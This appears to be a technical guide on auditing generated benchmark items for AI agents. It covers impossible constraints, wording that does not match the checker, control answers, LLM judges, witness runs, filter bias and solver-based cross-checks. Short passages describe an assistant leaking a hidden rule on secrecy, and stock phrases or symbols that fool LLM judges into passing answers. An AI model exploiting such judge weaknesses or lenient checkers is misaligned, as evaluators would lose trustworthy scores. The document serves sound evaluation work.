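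In the study's most striking result, the failure rate fell to between 2.6% and 19.6% when one model planned the work and another carried it out. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B failed to stop on 57.8% of the tasks, but the rate was only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Writing a plan may well reveal that a tool is missing. However, the study tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so here too it is unclear how often they would have abandoned feasible ones.

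The study also reports that models often completed the infeasible tasks correctly, 678 times for Qwen3.5-9B. But for every model and benchmark, this count equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop, so it probably counts attempts, not correct answers. In 91 of 100 such cases sampled, the model answered without using any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. A model might also already know the information a dictionary would provide. The annotators considered only whether other tools could serve as substitutes, so some of the 268 confirmed tasks may be infeasible only because the prompt forbids answers from memory.

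*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each feasible task with a twin on which the agent should not act, and gives credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so an agent that always stops earns none. When the reason not to act was a missing tool, 17 models succeeded on 67% of pairs on average, the best result among eight kinds of problem. An agent can also notice an obstacle without responding to it properly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a baseline agent identified 54 of 64 obstacles but met the full standard for responding to them in only 26 cases.

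The main lesson for benchmark builders from the eight overlooked substitutes is that an action may still be possible when no tool is named for it. An airline system with no tool for changing a flight may still let an agent cancel the booking and make a new one. The builder should write down what the action must change or find out, then look for any combination of the remaining tools that achieves it. It also helps to run agents again after removing a tool, because a single success shows that the task is still feasible.

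### Constraint (c) of the flight item

Constraint (c) requires the agent to pay with a travel voucher. It passes the first check because `book_flight` makes bookings, but fails the second because the tool accepts only a flight and a passenger as arguments.

The builder should look for a substitute before calling (c) impossible. `search_flights` only returns information. The user could promise through `ask_user` to pay by voucher, but nothing in the scenario would turn that promise into a payment. The starting data contain only flights and fares, so there is no stored payment method. None of the three tools offers a substitute, so (c) is impossible.

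The obvious repair is to give `book_flight` an argument for the payment method. If that argument needs a voucher code, the item fails the third check, because the code is not in the request or the starting data. The agent can't ask the user for it, because (b) forbids contact with the user. The builder can either put the code in the request, or delete (b) and make sure the simulated user knows the code. The voucher must also cover the cheapest fare, or the booking will still fail.

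If the system instead charged every booking to the voucher automatically, with the tool unchanged, (c) would become satisfiable but vacuous, because every agent that books a flight would satisfy it.

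## Checking that the wording and the checker ask for the same thing

An item can be impossible to pass even when its constraints are compatible and its tools are adequate, because the agent reads the wording of a constraint but is scored by its checker, and the two can differ. Generated constraints are prone to this because generators often produce the wording and the checker separately. A program draws a constraint type and a number, and stores the number as a setting for the checker. A language model then turns the constraint into a sentence or rewrites the whole prompt. If the model changes "fewer than 60 words" to "about 60 words", the checker still requires fewer than 60. ComplexIF checked that every number and quoted phrase survived the rewriting, which catches many such errors but misses this one because the number is still there. The wording may also refer to something ambiguous,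 such as a company policy that can be read two ways, when the checker accepts only one reading.

### Faults in IFEval

Two years after IFEval's release, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a list of its faulty prompts in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They drew on their own review and reports from other users, and found four classes of fault.

| Fault | Example | Prompts revised |
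|---|---|---|
| The checker's code does not fit the wording | The prompt requires "#" at least four times, but the code can count only the letters a to z | 37 |
| The checker's settings contradict the wording | The prompt requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker accepts only fewer than six | 5 |
| Typing error | The prompt requires exactly six asterisks and then shows seven | 1 |
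| Incompatible constraints | The answer must repeat a sentence that contains commas, word for word, and use no commas | 6 |

Of the 541 prompts, 49 (9%) were revised. This count excludes the "#" example, which Dong and colleagues fixed by changing the code to accept any character.

Most of the 49 faults probably did little harm. In 29 cases the prompt requires all capitals or all lowercase without naming a language, while the checker also requires English, but a model that receives an English prompt will nearly always answer in English. The eleven prompts with contradictory settings or incompatible constraints are more serious, because no answer that follows the whole prompt can pass. They lower the highest possible score by only 2 points, but that matters when comparing models that score close to the maximum. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the repaired prompts, which means about 22 failures, so these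 eleven could have increased its failures by up to half.

A builder can fix a mismatch by changing either the prompt or the checker. Dong and colleagues rewrote a prompt about the letter "o" to match the checker, so it now requires fewer than six, the opposite of the original constraint. This is fine if any limit on a letter will do. If a rule has a purpose, such as asking before a purchase, the builder should change the checker instead.

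### Giving the judge the checker's code

Dong and colleagues repaired IFEval because they wanted to expand it into IFEval++, which adds nine variants of every prompt. Three rephrase the prompt, three add an unscored format requirement, and three change the task or the constraint's values, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A language model wrote the variants, and any of them could have introduced a new mismatch, so a judge model, GPT-5-mini, then checked them.

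The judge receives the prompt, the checker's settings and the checker's program code. Without the code, it would have to guess what a checker called "letter frequency" counts, and it couldn't know that "#" falls outside the range. It may accept an item only if:

1. The prompt states a requirement for every setting of the checker.
2. An answer in the format that the prompt requires can pass the code, down to the punctuation.
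3. Nothing else in the prompt contradicts the constraints that the checker tests.

Wording that is stricter or looser than the setting counts as a mismatch, and the judge's default verdict is "invalid".

The first condition catches a checker setting that the prompt doesn't mention, but not a requirement in the prompt that has no checker. IFEval++ has to allow such requirements because it adds some on purpose. A builder who intends to score every constraint should also test that each requirement in the prompt has a checker.

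To measure the judge's accuracy, Dong and colleagues had a language model write variants with deliberate errors. The judge caught 898 of 900 while they were still refining its prompt, and 2,997 of 3,000 in a larger test afterwards. These sets contained no error-free variants, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

The only evidence on false alarms comes from IFEval's 541 prompts before the repairs, on which Dong and colleagues report a precision of 90.0%. Precision normally means that 90% of the flagged prompts were faulty. If the judge caught all 49 faulty prompts, it must have flagged about 54, and the five false alarms are 1% of the sound prompts. The figure could also mean that 90% of all the prompts passed. The judge would again have flagged about 54, but Dong and colleagues say only that "many" of these were flawed or ambiguous, so the false-alarm rate could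 be several times higher. Either rate is tolerable for a generator that can write another variant.

### Testing a checker with known answers

A judge can misread the checker's code, so a more direct test is to run the checker on answers the builder already knows are correct or incorrect.

| Answer | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A known good answer | Pass | The checker is too strict, or broken |
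| An empty answer, or a run in which the agent does nothing | Fail | The item gives free points |
| A near miss, such as the good answer with one step missing or one value slightly off | Fail | The checker is too lenient |
| A good answer in another form, for example with a harmless extra look-up | Pass | The checker accepts only one solution |

The builder should write these answers from the wording alone. Someone who worked from the settings of IFEval's letter checker instead would write a "good" answer with five o's, and the test would not reveal any problem.

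The empty answer has to fail the item as a whole, but it need not fail every checker in it. An agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition, so for an empty run the checker for "never delete a record" should return 1, while the checker for the request, v₀, should return 0.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied these controls to the official checkers of several agent benchmarks. When a benchmark supplied the reference solution as a list of actions, they made near misses mechanically by removing one action or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. They also tested the controls on two of the benchmarks by deleting one part of a checker at a time. If no answer's verdict changed, the set of answers was too weak to test that part.

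One of the benchmarks, τ²-bench, grades mainly by the final database, as τ-bench does. On 89 of its 146 airline and banking tasks, every control got the right verdict. On another 33, the checker rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss. It rejected only 53% of a task's near misses on average, so an agent that skips a required step on one of these tasks, or gets one argument slightly wrong, passes about half the time.

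An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the 146 tasks, all in the airline domain, and so would score 16% overall. On these tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, for example because the airline's policy forbids what the customer wants, and the checker doesn't require any particular information in the agent's messages. An agent that crashes at the start therefore gets the same score as one that explains the refusal. Requiring the message to contain a specific fact, such as the reason for the refusal, would fix most of these cases.

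Someone has to review the near misses that pass, because some of them are correct. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, 15 of them because the alteration had no real effect. The other ten exposed a fault in the tests.

### Checkers that a model wrote

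This audit aimed to find official verdicts reliable enough to evaluate generated checkers. In Veritas, a coding agent writes a checker from the task and its starting data, without the reference solution. The agent also receives a list of the evidence the checker will have, a library of domain rules for tasks that involve dialogue, and nine principles, one of which is to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct answers from wrong ones.

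On τ²-bench, Veritas's checkers agreed with the official verdicts more closely than checkers from seven ordinary coding agents using the same model. Veritas scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the others scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Without the nine principles, Veritas fell to 0.25 because the agent wrote more requirements and its checkers rejected more correct runs.

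Generated checkers most often err by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers rejected 97% of the empty runs and 89% of the altered solutions that were wrong, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In an airline task from τ²-bench, a checker that Claude Code wrote without the extra guidance rejected a correct booking because it included a free bag. Claude Code had looked through the existing bookings of that fare class, found none with a bag, and inferred that no free bags were allowed. Under the airline's policy, which Claude Code couldn't see, this customer was entitled to one.

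Ye and colleagues corrected similar faults in CCTU. A model-written check for Markdown formatting required a heading, a list and emphasised text, until annotators changed it to accept any one of them. A check for JSON also counted words, so an answer of the wrong length failed two constraints instead of one. This lowers the constraint-level score but leaves the all-or-nothing score unchanged.

Some generated checkers are too lenient as well. *EvalBuilder* (2026) describes a task to repair a function that returns a repeated value instead of its position. The agent-written checker starts at 0.1, adds 0.45 if the explanation contains certain keywords, and adds another 0.45 if the code contains text matching "return i". It never runs the code, so a broken program containing that text can get full marks. The checker also withholds 0.45 from a correct program that names the variable `position`.

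The official checkers that Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined mostly had the opposite fault of accepting wrong answers. The known good answer is therefore the control most likely to reveal a fault in a generated checker, while near misses are more useful for testing checkers that people wrote.

### Code or an LLM judge

A checking program may measure the wrong thing. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine samples of answers that had narrowly failed, then verified the model's objections by hand. When a model quoted the prompt's formatting instruction before answering, the program read the quotation instead of the final answer. This affected at least 7,581 scored rows. Another function mishandled JSON and tables when splitting answers into sentences. Narrow failures can reveal code that is too strict, but the builder should also sample passing answers, because code that is too lenient passes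 answers that should fail.

An LLM judge can cope with unexpected formats and assess tone, but it is bad at counting. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 820 texts, 429 of which broke at least one constraint. All the methods in this table used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Faulty texts accepted (of 429) | Sound texts rejected (of 391) |
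|---|---|---|
| The judge assesses the whole instruction at once | 347 | 2 |
| The judge assesses each constraint, and a program combines the verdicts | 81 | 49 |
| As above, but with generated code for constraints such as word counts | 23 | 18 |

The plain judge accepted 81% of the faulty texts, partly because it estimated word counts instead of counting. Splitting the instruction into separate constraints removed most of these errors, and checking some constraints with code removed most of the rest. This third method works only if the model can tell which constraints code can check. With GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than the plain judge. The model misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 cases, and its code for checking a topic might only look for a word such as "education".

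GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer judges are much more accurate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models against 2,458 human labels, averaging each judge's accuracy on met requirements and on unmet ones. The best judge reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding-agent traces, close to the human reference scores of 94.5% and 90.5%. The coding traces are about seven times as long as the reports, and requirements about tool use and project rules were the hardest to judge. In one example, based on a real case, an assistant must keep its hidden instructions secret. It refuses to reveal a password-like key but quotes the hidden rule against revealing it, and the judge wrongly passes the response because the key stayed secret.

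Even this accuracy is low for an all-or-nothing score. If a judge wrongly rejects 10.6% of met constraints and its errors are independent, an agent that meets all twelve constraints of an item passes only 26% of the time. Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, reports that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes.

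The same controls work on LLM judges. MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, uses a single judge for all 500 of its tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that this judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given identical input twice, and that it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. Its prompt allows numerical errors of up to 5%, which one line of code could check correctly every time, but the judge rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40.

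Tests of an LLM judge should include some nonsense answers as well as the empty answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could pass as a correct answer. Such inputs raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

On narrow questions, code and LLM judges can agree almost completely. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, a program and an LLM judge gave the same verdict on 737 of 744 checks. The program's errors included misread spoken postal codes, while the LLM judges' errors included missed clauses and a verdict that contradicted its quoted evidence. An earlier judge, which assessed statements in prose, had agreed with the program on only 76 of 88 calls. Asking explicit questions and supplying the matching evidence raised this to 85. A builder can therefore use code to check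 counts, exact phrases and tool calls, ask an LLM judge narrow questions about everything else, and run both on a sample to see where they disagree.

### Constraint (e) of the flight item

Constraint (e) allows at most two searches, but its checker accepts only traces with exactly one. Constraints (a), (b) and (c) still make the whole item impossible, so there is no complete run to test. The checker for (e) needs only a trace, though, so the builder can test it on short ones written by hand.

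| Searches in the trace | Obeys the wording | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Fail |
| 1 | Yes | Pass |
| 2 | Yes | Fail |
| 3 | No | Fail |

Testing a single known good answer would probably miss the fault, because the shortest correct run makes one search. The near miss with three searches also gets the right verdict. For any numerical limit, the builder should test the limit itself and the values on either side of it. Here the trace with two searches reveals the problem. The trace with no searches does too, because an agent that books without searching hasn't broken (e), though it may well fail the request.

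The obvious repair is to make the checker accept any number up to two. The builder also has to decide whether a search that returns an error counts, and state the decision in the wording.

After this repair, (e) may be vacuous. `search_flights` returns the fares along with the flights, so one search should normally be enough, and agents may rarely make more than two even without a limit. This would have been hard to notice before, because the faulty checker failed agents that searched twice. If runs without (e) confirm that agents rarely make more than two searches, the builder can lower the limit to one in both the wording and the checker.

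## Proving that an item can be solved by solving it

Suppose the builder repairs the flight item by deleting (b) and (d), giving `book_flight` an argument for payment, putting a voucher code in the request, and lowering the limit in (e) to one search. This looks right on paper, but the surest way to find out whether the item now works is to complete it:

1. `search_flights` returns the flights from Lisbon to Oslo with their fares.
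2. `ask_user` puts the cheapest flight to the user, who agrees to it.
3. `book_flight` books that flight for the passenger, with the voucher as payment.

If every checker returns 1, these three calls are a witness run, and they establish three of the five conditions of validity. One trace met all the constraints, so they are jointly satisfiable. It used only the agent's tools, so the tools permit compliance. It also fulfilled the request, so the item is feasible. The run does not show whether any constraint is vacuous or whether the checkers match the wording of the constraints.

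### One success against many failures

The proof requires sound checkers, which never accept a trace that breaks the wording. A trace that passes sound checkers lies in R ∩ S(q) ∩ S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ), so the set isn't empty. Checkers that are too strict don't invalidate the proof, because any trace they accept also obeys the wording. Lenient checkers can certify an impossible item, and repeated attempts make this more likely. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark for agents that work with images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that their LLM judge passed 2 of 56 runs that people had marked as failures (3.6%). At that rate, if the judge's errors are independent, an impossible item has a 25% chance of at least one false pass in eight attempts.

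A failure is evidence only about the model that failed. If a model solves an item with probability q on each attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After eight failures, q could still plausibly be as high as 31%, and after 369 failures, as high as 0.8%. Another model may also do much better. One constraint in ComplexIF asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models failed it in all 369 attempts, but Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in four of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in two.

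Even the same model can later solve problems on which it once scored zero. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a study of synthetic training problems, an intervention raised a model's average score on 98 problems from 0% to 46.9%, and the model solved 78 of them at least once.

A witness can come from four sources, which differ in cost and in what they miss.

| Who solves the item | Main advantage | Main weakness |
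|---|---|---|
| The author, with a reference solution | Cheap, and independent of any model's ability | May solve a different task from the one in the request |
| A strong model, in repeated attempts | Has only the information that a tested agent has | Loses hard items |
| A model that knows the expected answer | Loses fewer hard items | May rely on information that a tested agent can't get |
| A person | Can notice that a task makes no sense | Slow and expensive |

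### Replaying the author's solution

Many benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, already have a reference solution for each item, so the builder only has to run it. Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *τ-Emotion-Bench* for tasks in ten areas of customer service, such as airlines, banking and telehealth. The simulated users are anxious, angry or otherwise emotional, and can end the conversation if the agent annoys them.

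The generator starts from a sequence of tool calls, fills in the arguments from the database, and has a language model turn the result into a request. A program replays the calls to confirm that they run, and a language model judges only the cases where the replay is inconclusive. These checks and a trial run with an agent reduced 2,266 candidates to 884 for manual review, and 580 entered the benchmark.

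The reviewers still had to correct 101 of the 580 tasks (17%). Some reference solutions had a wrong argument, some lacked a necessary action, and others included an unnecessary one. The replay could hardly have caught such errors, because an agent succeeds in this benchmark if its final database matches the one the reference solution produces. The reference solution therefore passes by definition, even if it does something the user didn't ask for. An agent that did what the user wanted would then fail.

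A replay also leaves out the conversation. In 23 tasks, the request contained an internal identifier, such as a payment ID, that a real customer wouldn't know. The reviewers replaced these with details such as the last four digits of a card. One published request still includes a support ticket number that the system assigns only when the agent opens the ticket. The task can still be solved, but the number shows that the generator worked backwards from the solution to write the request.

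A second solution, from someone who didn't write the first, helps with both problems. Singh and colleagues had a person take the agent's place on selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial, and the person completed them. Tasks that models solve regularly don't need this check, so reserving it for the failed ones is a sensible use of expensive human time.

The second solver can also be a model. *ProgAgent* (2026), which generates training tasks for tool-using agents, first certifies each task with a reference solution. An independent agent then writes and runs its own solution and checks whether the tools, data and checker agree with the instruction. If it finds a problem, the task goes back for repair and another audit.

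### Eight attempts at every ComplexIF task

ComplexIF, from November 2026, uses a program to combine constraints with a topic at random, so its items have no author's solution to replay. Xu and colleagues relied instead on a strong model's attempts at the items. They tried to prevent most conflicts before that stage, at least in the half of the benchmark where programs check the constraints.

The topics come from requests in three existing benchmarks. A language model removes every requirement on length, format, wording or tone from each request, so that an old word limit can't clash with a new one. If no task remains, the researchers drop the request.

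A program draws one to three new constraints from IFBench's test set. Some of these dictate the entire response, for example by requiring one of four fixed options and no explanation. The researchers marked six such constraints by hand and never combined them with others.

A language model plans four to ten messages from the user. Its prompt lets the messages request content, such as an explanation of some causes, but not mention tables, headings, word counts or style, so they shouldn't contradict a constraint that is added separately.

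Another prompt rewrites the messages to include each constraint in one of them, keeping numbers in digits and quoted phrases unchanged. A program compares the versions before and after rewriting and discards the task if a number or quoted phrase is missing. During the conversation, the simulated user adapts each planned message to the assistant's last reply. If the adapted message loses a number or quoted phrase, the simulated user sends the planned one instead.

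GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant and then writes up to eight versions of the final response. The task is kept only if at least one version meets every constraint.

The filter left 2,243 tasks. Xu and colleagues then removed 26 that were too long for some of the models they planned to test, and 71 with constraint types that don't combine with ordinary topics or with other constraints. To balance the rest, they capped each constraint type at 50 tasks, which left 1,245.

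The 71 tasks are the most instructive because each had a witness. One of the removed constraint types accepts only a list of 27 European capitals in a fixed order. A model can produce that list, but not while also answering a question about something else. The filter missed this because this half of ComplexIF has no checker for the request itself, the v₀ of the flight item. A witness here therefore proves only that the constraints can be satisfied together, not that the item is feasible. A judge that checks whether the witness also answers the user's question would catch such tasks.

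The other half of ComplexIF uses rubrics, and most of their criteria need an LLM judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these tasks and attempted each up to eight times, and a task stayed if one attempt met the whole rubric. Later, Xu and colleagues found 462 criteria that could not be judged from the final response, such as whether the assistant's first reply included something. They removed these criteria, along with 17 tasks that had no other criteria, leaving 1,471 tasks and 10,003 criteria.

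Criteria about earlier replies probably survived because Opus rewrote all of the assistant's replies at each attempt, whereas a tested model writes only the last one. The earlier replies are fixed for the tested model, so a criterion about them is either already met or impossible to meet. A solution therefore proves that a test item can be solved only if it was produced in the same setup as the test.

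A witness can also stop passing when the checker changes. When Xu and colleagues updated their checkers to the latest IFBench code, the saved responses to three tasks no longer passed. They kept the three tasks, which now count as failures for every model. A builder who saves the witnesses can rerun the checkers on them after each change with almost no effort.

Saved witnesses also show that a task can be solved even when every tested model fails it. Without them, the 36% of tasks that all 14 tested models failed would look like the first candidates for deletion.

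### What eight attempts throw away

The filter wrongly rejects a solvable item when every attempt fails. The table gives the probability of this, (1 − q)ⁿ, for different numbers of attempts.

| Model's success rate on the item (q) | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
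| 1% | 92% | 72% | 28% |

Eight attempts are enough for items of moderate difficulty, but the filter still discards most of the hard ones. Success rates fall as constraints are added, so it also discards a larger share of the items with more constraints. Suppose a model meets each constraint 40% of the time, independently. Each attempt then succeeds 40% of the time on items with one constraint, 16% with two and 6.4% with three, and after eight attempts the filter discards 2%, 25% and 59% of them, respectively. In ComplexIF, about 65% of the tasks had a single constraint before the balancing and 46% afterwards, though the first figure also depends on how many tasks of each size the generator produced.

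The rejected items include both impossible items and ones that are merely hard. For example, assume that 10% of the candidates are impossible and that an item is rejected when the model fails it in eight independent attempts. If the model solves each possible item on 20% of attempts, 40% of the rejected items are impossible. If it solves them on only 5% of attempts, 14% of the rejected items are impossible. A builder who counts every rejected item as defective would therefore badly overestimate the generator's error rate.

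More attempts help, but less than the table suggests, because benchmark items vary widely in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined older models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to make a model misbehave. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems usually shrank much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because many problems had success rates close to zero.

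Suppose that the success rates q of solvable items have a density proportional to 1/√q, which puts many items near zero. A filter would then lose 30% of the solvable items with eight attempts per item, 10% with 80, and still 3% with 800.

Results on *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking workflows, suggest how many valid items the filter could remove in practice. In eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, a Gemini model never fully solved 6, and an Opus model never fully solved 8. If all the tasks are possible, the filter would have removed 24% of them with Gemini as the solver and 32% with Opus. Opus was more consistent, solving six tasks on every attempt, while Gemini solved none every time. But a filter needs only one success per item, so a solver that occasionally solves many tasks is more useful than one that reliably solves fewer.

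The solver's ability also affects how varied the remaining items are. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), automatic filtering narrowed the mix of generated tasks with Llama-3.1-8B but left it about the same with the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. In ComplexIF, 13 of the 14 tested models scored higher, by up to 12 points, on the 235 tasks that Opus kept than on the 1,010 that GPT-5.4 kept. A builder who mixes tasks from two filter models should therefore record which model kept each one.

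*ProgAgent* uses an even stricter filter. It has DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt each task eight times at each of four sizes, and drops the task if the success rate at any size is zero or at least 80%. This removed 35 of 250 tasks. A task that the model solves 20% of the time at every size has a 52% chance of being dropped. The filter makes sense for training, because a model learns little from a task it never solves. But a benchmark should keep a task that has a certified reference solution, even if every attempt fails.

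Concentrating extra attempts on the items that have no known solution yet, preferably with a different model, uses less compute than giving every item more attempts. If someone can write the task as formulas, a solver program can find the solution instead. *Anchor* (2026) generates sourcing and manufacturing tasks this way. It rejected 732 sets of parameters before it had 300 tasks with a certified solution. Hard tasks took longer to solve (5.9 seconds on average, against 0.04 seconds for easy ones) but were not rejected for being hard.

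### Giving the model the answer

Another way to keep hard items is to make them easier for the solver but not for the models being tested. *MM-ToolSandBox* contains 258 scenarios in which an agent must read information from several images and act on it using tools chosen from a set of 511. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, succeeded in only 48.8% of them, so filtering out the scenarios it failed in a single unaided attempt would have discarded about half of the sound ones.

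For the solvability check, Ma and colleagues therefore also gave Claude 4.5 Opus the expected changes to the data, the criteria for success and a list of the tools it would need. A scenario passed if the resulting data matched the expected data with a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 and an LLM judge approved the run. A failure with this information is much better evidence of a defect, since the model no longer has to interpret the images or work out a plan.

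An assisted model's success proves less than an unaided model's. If the images don't contain a price that the agent needs, a model that already has the price can still finish the task. Keren and colleagues hid some of the arguments from TASTE's verifier for this reason. Ma and colleagues instead had three experts review 100 scenarios each, using the images, the assisted run and the judge's verdict. The experts checked that each run marked successful had truly succeeded and that the references to the images were unambiguous. For each failed run, they decided whether the scenario was at fault or the result differed only in a minor detail.

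The experts corrected about 50 of the 300 scenarios and removed 42. The most common correction was to add a record that the starting data lacked, after which the assisted model tried the scenario again. The corrected scenarios stayed in the benchmark, whereas a filter that made no repairs would have deleted many of them.

### The model that ran the filter

If a model decides which items stay, the benchmark may favour that model. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might be tested on 100 solvable items. Both solve 60 of the items half the time. Of the other 40, A solves 20 half the time and B solves them 5% of the time, while the remaining 20 have these rates reversed. Each model's expected score is 41%. If the benchmark keeps only items that A solves at least once in eight attempts, it keeps nearly all of those A solves half the time but only a third of the 20 that suit B. On the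 items that remain, A's expected score is 46% and B's is 40%.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) provides the best measurements of such an effect, though for the opposite kind of filter, which keeps the questions that few models on a panel can answer. One model's result decides whether a question is kept only when the other models' results leave it right at the cutoff. The question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it, so being on the panel can only lower the model's score on the answers used for filtering. In a test with programming tasks, the penalty was 4.07 points on a panel of eight models and 0.39 points on a panel of 96.

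By the same algebra, a filter that keeps the items a model solves should favour that model. This is an inference from Li's result, and Li did not measure it. The effect should also be smaller in practice, because the tested model writes new answers. When Li scored models on answers to a different prompt format, which had played no part in the filtering, the penalty was about a third as large. Models outside an eight-model panel also lost 0.66 points when half the panel came from their family.

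A filter's effect can be largely specific to one model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered its legal questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20% of them from the answer options alone, but GPT-5.6 could still answer 52% that way.

There is little direct evidence on solvability filters. In the rubric half of ComplexIF, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, filtered them, served as one of the three judges and finished first. It led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.0 points when it was the judge, 3.2 points when GPT-OSS 120B was and 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 was, so some of the lead depends on the judge. The rest could come from the filter or from real ability, and it isn't possible to separate the two using these scores.

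Ma and colleagues warn that using Claude 4.5 Opus as the assisted solver might inflate the scores of Claude models. Opus did come first, but only two scenarios ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A side experiment allows a rough test. The researchers had GPT-5.4 generate 100 scenarios from outlines they had already used, and didn't put them through the solvability check. Opus scored 9.5 points above the average of the two non-Claude models tested on these scenarios, compared with 14 points above it on 100 scenarios from the released benchmark. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 7.5 points below that average on the new scenarios and 3 points below it on the released ones. Both Claude models thus did 4.5 points better, relative to the others, on the scenarios Opus had checked. The difference could come from Opus's role as solver, but it could also be due to chance, with only 100 scenarios in each set, or to the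 sets having different generators.

Builders usually choose strong models as filters, so simply comparing filter models with all other models would be misleading. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, attributes the higher scores of its filter families to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. More fairly, it also compares Claude Sonnet 4, the only model version used in both the filtering and the evaluation, with other Claude models.

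The simplest precaution is to leave the filter model out of the ranking. ComplexIF used GPT-5.4 to filter its program-checked tasks, keeping 81% of them, and did not include it among the 14 models tested. A builder who wants to rank every leading model can instead keep an item if any one of several models from different families solves it. This also keeps more hard items, since a task that one model almost never solves may be fairly easy for another.

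## Cross-checking rules and checkers with a logic solver

A witness run proves that at least one trace can pass an item, but not that the checkers accept the right traces. Testing the checkers on known answers helps, but covers only the answers someone thought of. A logic solver can search every trace up to a given length for one on which the rules and the checkers disagree, once the builder has written both as formulas. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true at once, and gives an example if they can.

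*MANTRA* applies this idea to agent tasks generated from procedural manuals. It uses Z3 as the solver and GPT-5.4 for every step that needs a language model.

### Two versions of the same rules

One of the manuals covers hardware purchasing. Staff must take an item from the warehouse if it is in stock. They may order a new one only if it is out of stock and they have looked for a refurbished unit in an older system, the legacy portal. The generator turns such a manual into test cases in four steps:

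1. A program splits the manual into passages and samples a few, favouring those it has used least. The language model picks out the tools that these passages concern.
2. The model writes four scenarios with starting data. In one, Maya Torres needs a Dell monitor, which is in stock. The request must state any fact that the agent can't look up, such as that nobody has placed an order yet.
3. For each scenario, the model writes a set of trace checks, which are small checkers that read only the tool calls.
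4. Separately, the model describes the sampled passages as a world model, which lists when each tool may be called and what the call changes.

The checks come in a few fixed forms, including these:

| Check | A trace passes if |
|---|---|
| call(A) | It contains the call A |
| no_call(A) | It does not contain A |
| precedes(A, B) | It contains both calls, with an A before a B |
| after(A, B) | Every A comes after some B, or A never occurs |

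The flight item's rule to ask before booking has the same ambiguity. Its strict reading corresponds to "precedes" and its lenient reading to "after".

The world model for the purchasing passages looks roughly like this:

| Tool | Permitted when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `check_inventory` | Always | The inventory has been checked |
| `assign_warehouse_picker` | The item is in stock and the inventory has been checked | A picker is assigned |
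| `check_legacy_portal` | Always | The portal has been checked |
| `create_purchase_order` | The item is out of stock and the portal has been checked | An order exists |

### The forward and backward queries

A program translates the checks and the world model into formulas about traces of at most 16 calls. Let xᵢ be the tool called at step i. The rule for warehouse pickers then becomes, for every i from 1 to 16:

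if xᵢ = `assign_warehouse_picker`, then the item is in stock and the inventory has been checked before step i, and a picker is assigned after it

An early version of the monitor item required calls to `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker` but said nothing about their order. The forward query finds omissions of this kind by looking for a trace that passes every check but breaks the world model:

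V ∧ M_other ∧ M_effects ∧ ¬M_conditions

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". V means that every check passes. M_conditions and M_effects are the conditions and effects of the tools that the checks mention, and M_other is the part of the world model that covers the remaining tools. The query also fixes the starting data. A simpler query, V ∧ ¬M, would let the solver violate any part of the world model M, for example with an ill-timed call to an unrelated tool. Such a result would reveal little about the checks.

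For the monitor, Z3 returned a trace that assigns a picker and then checks the inventory. The repair added the check precedes(`check_inventory`, `assign_warehouse_picker`), which translates to:

for some i < j ≤ 16, xᵢ = `check_inventory` and xⱼ = `assign_warehouse_picker`

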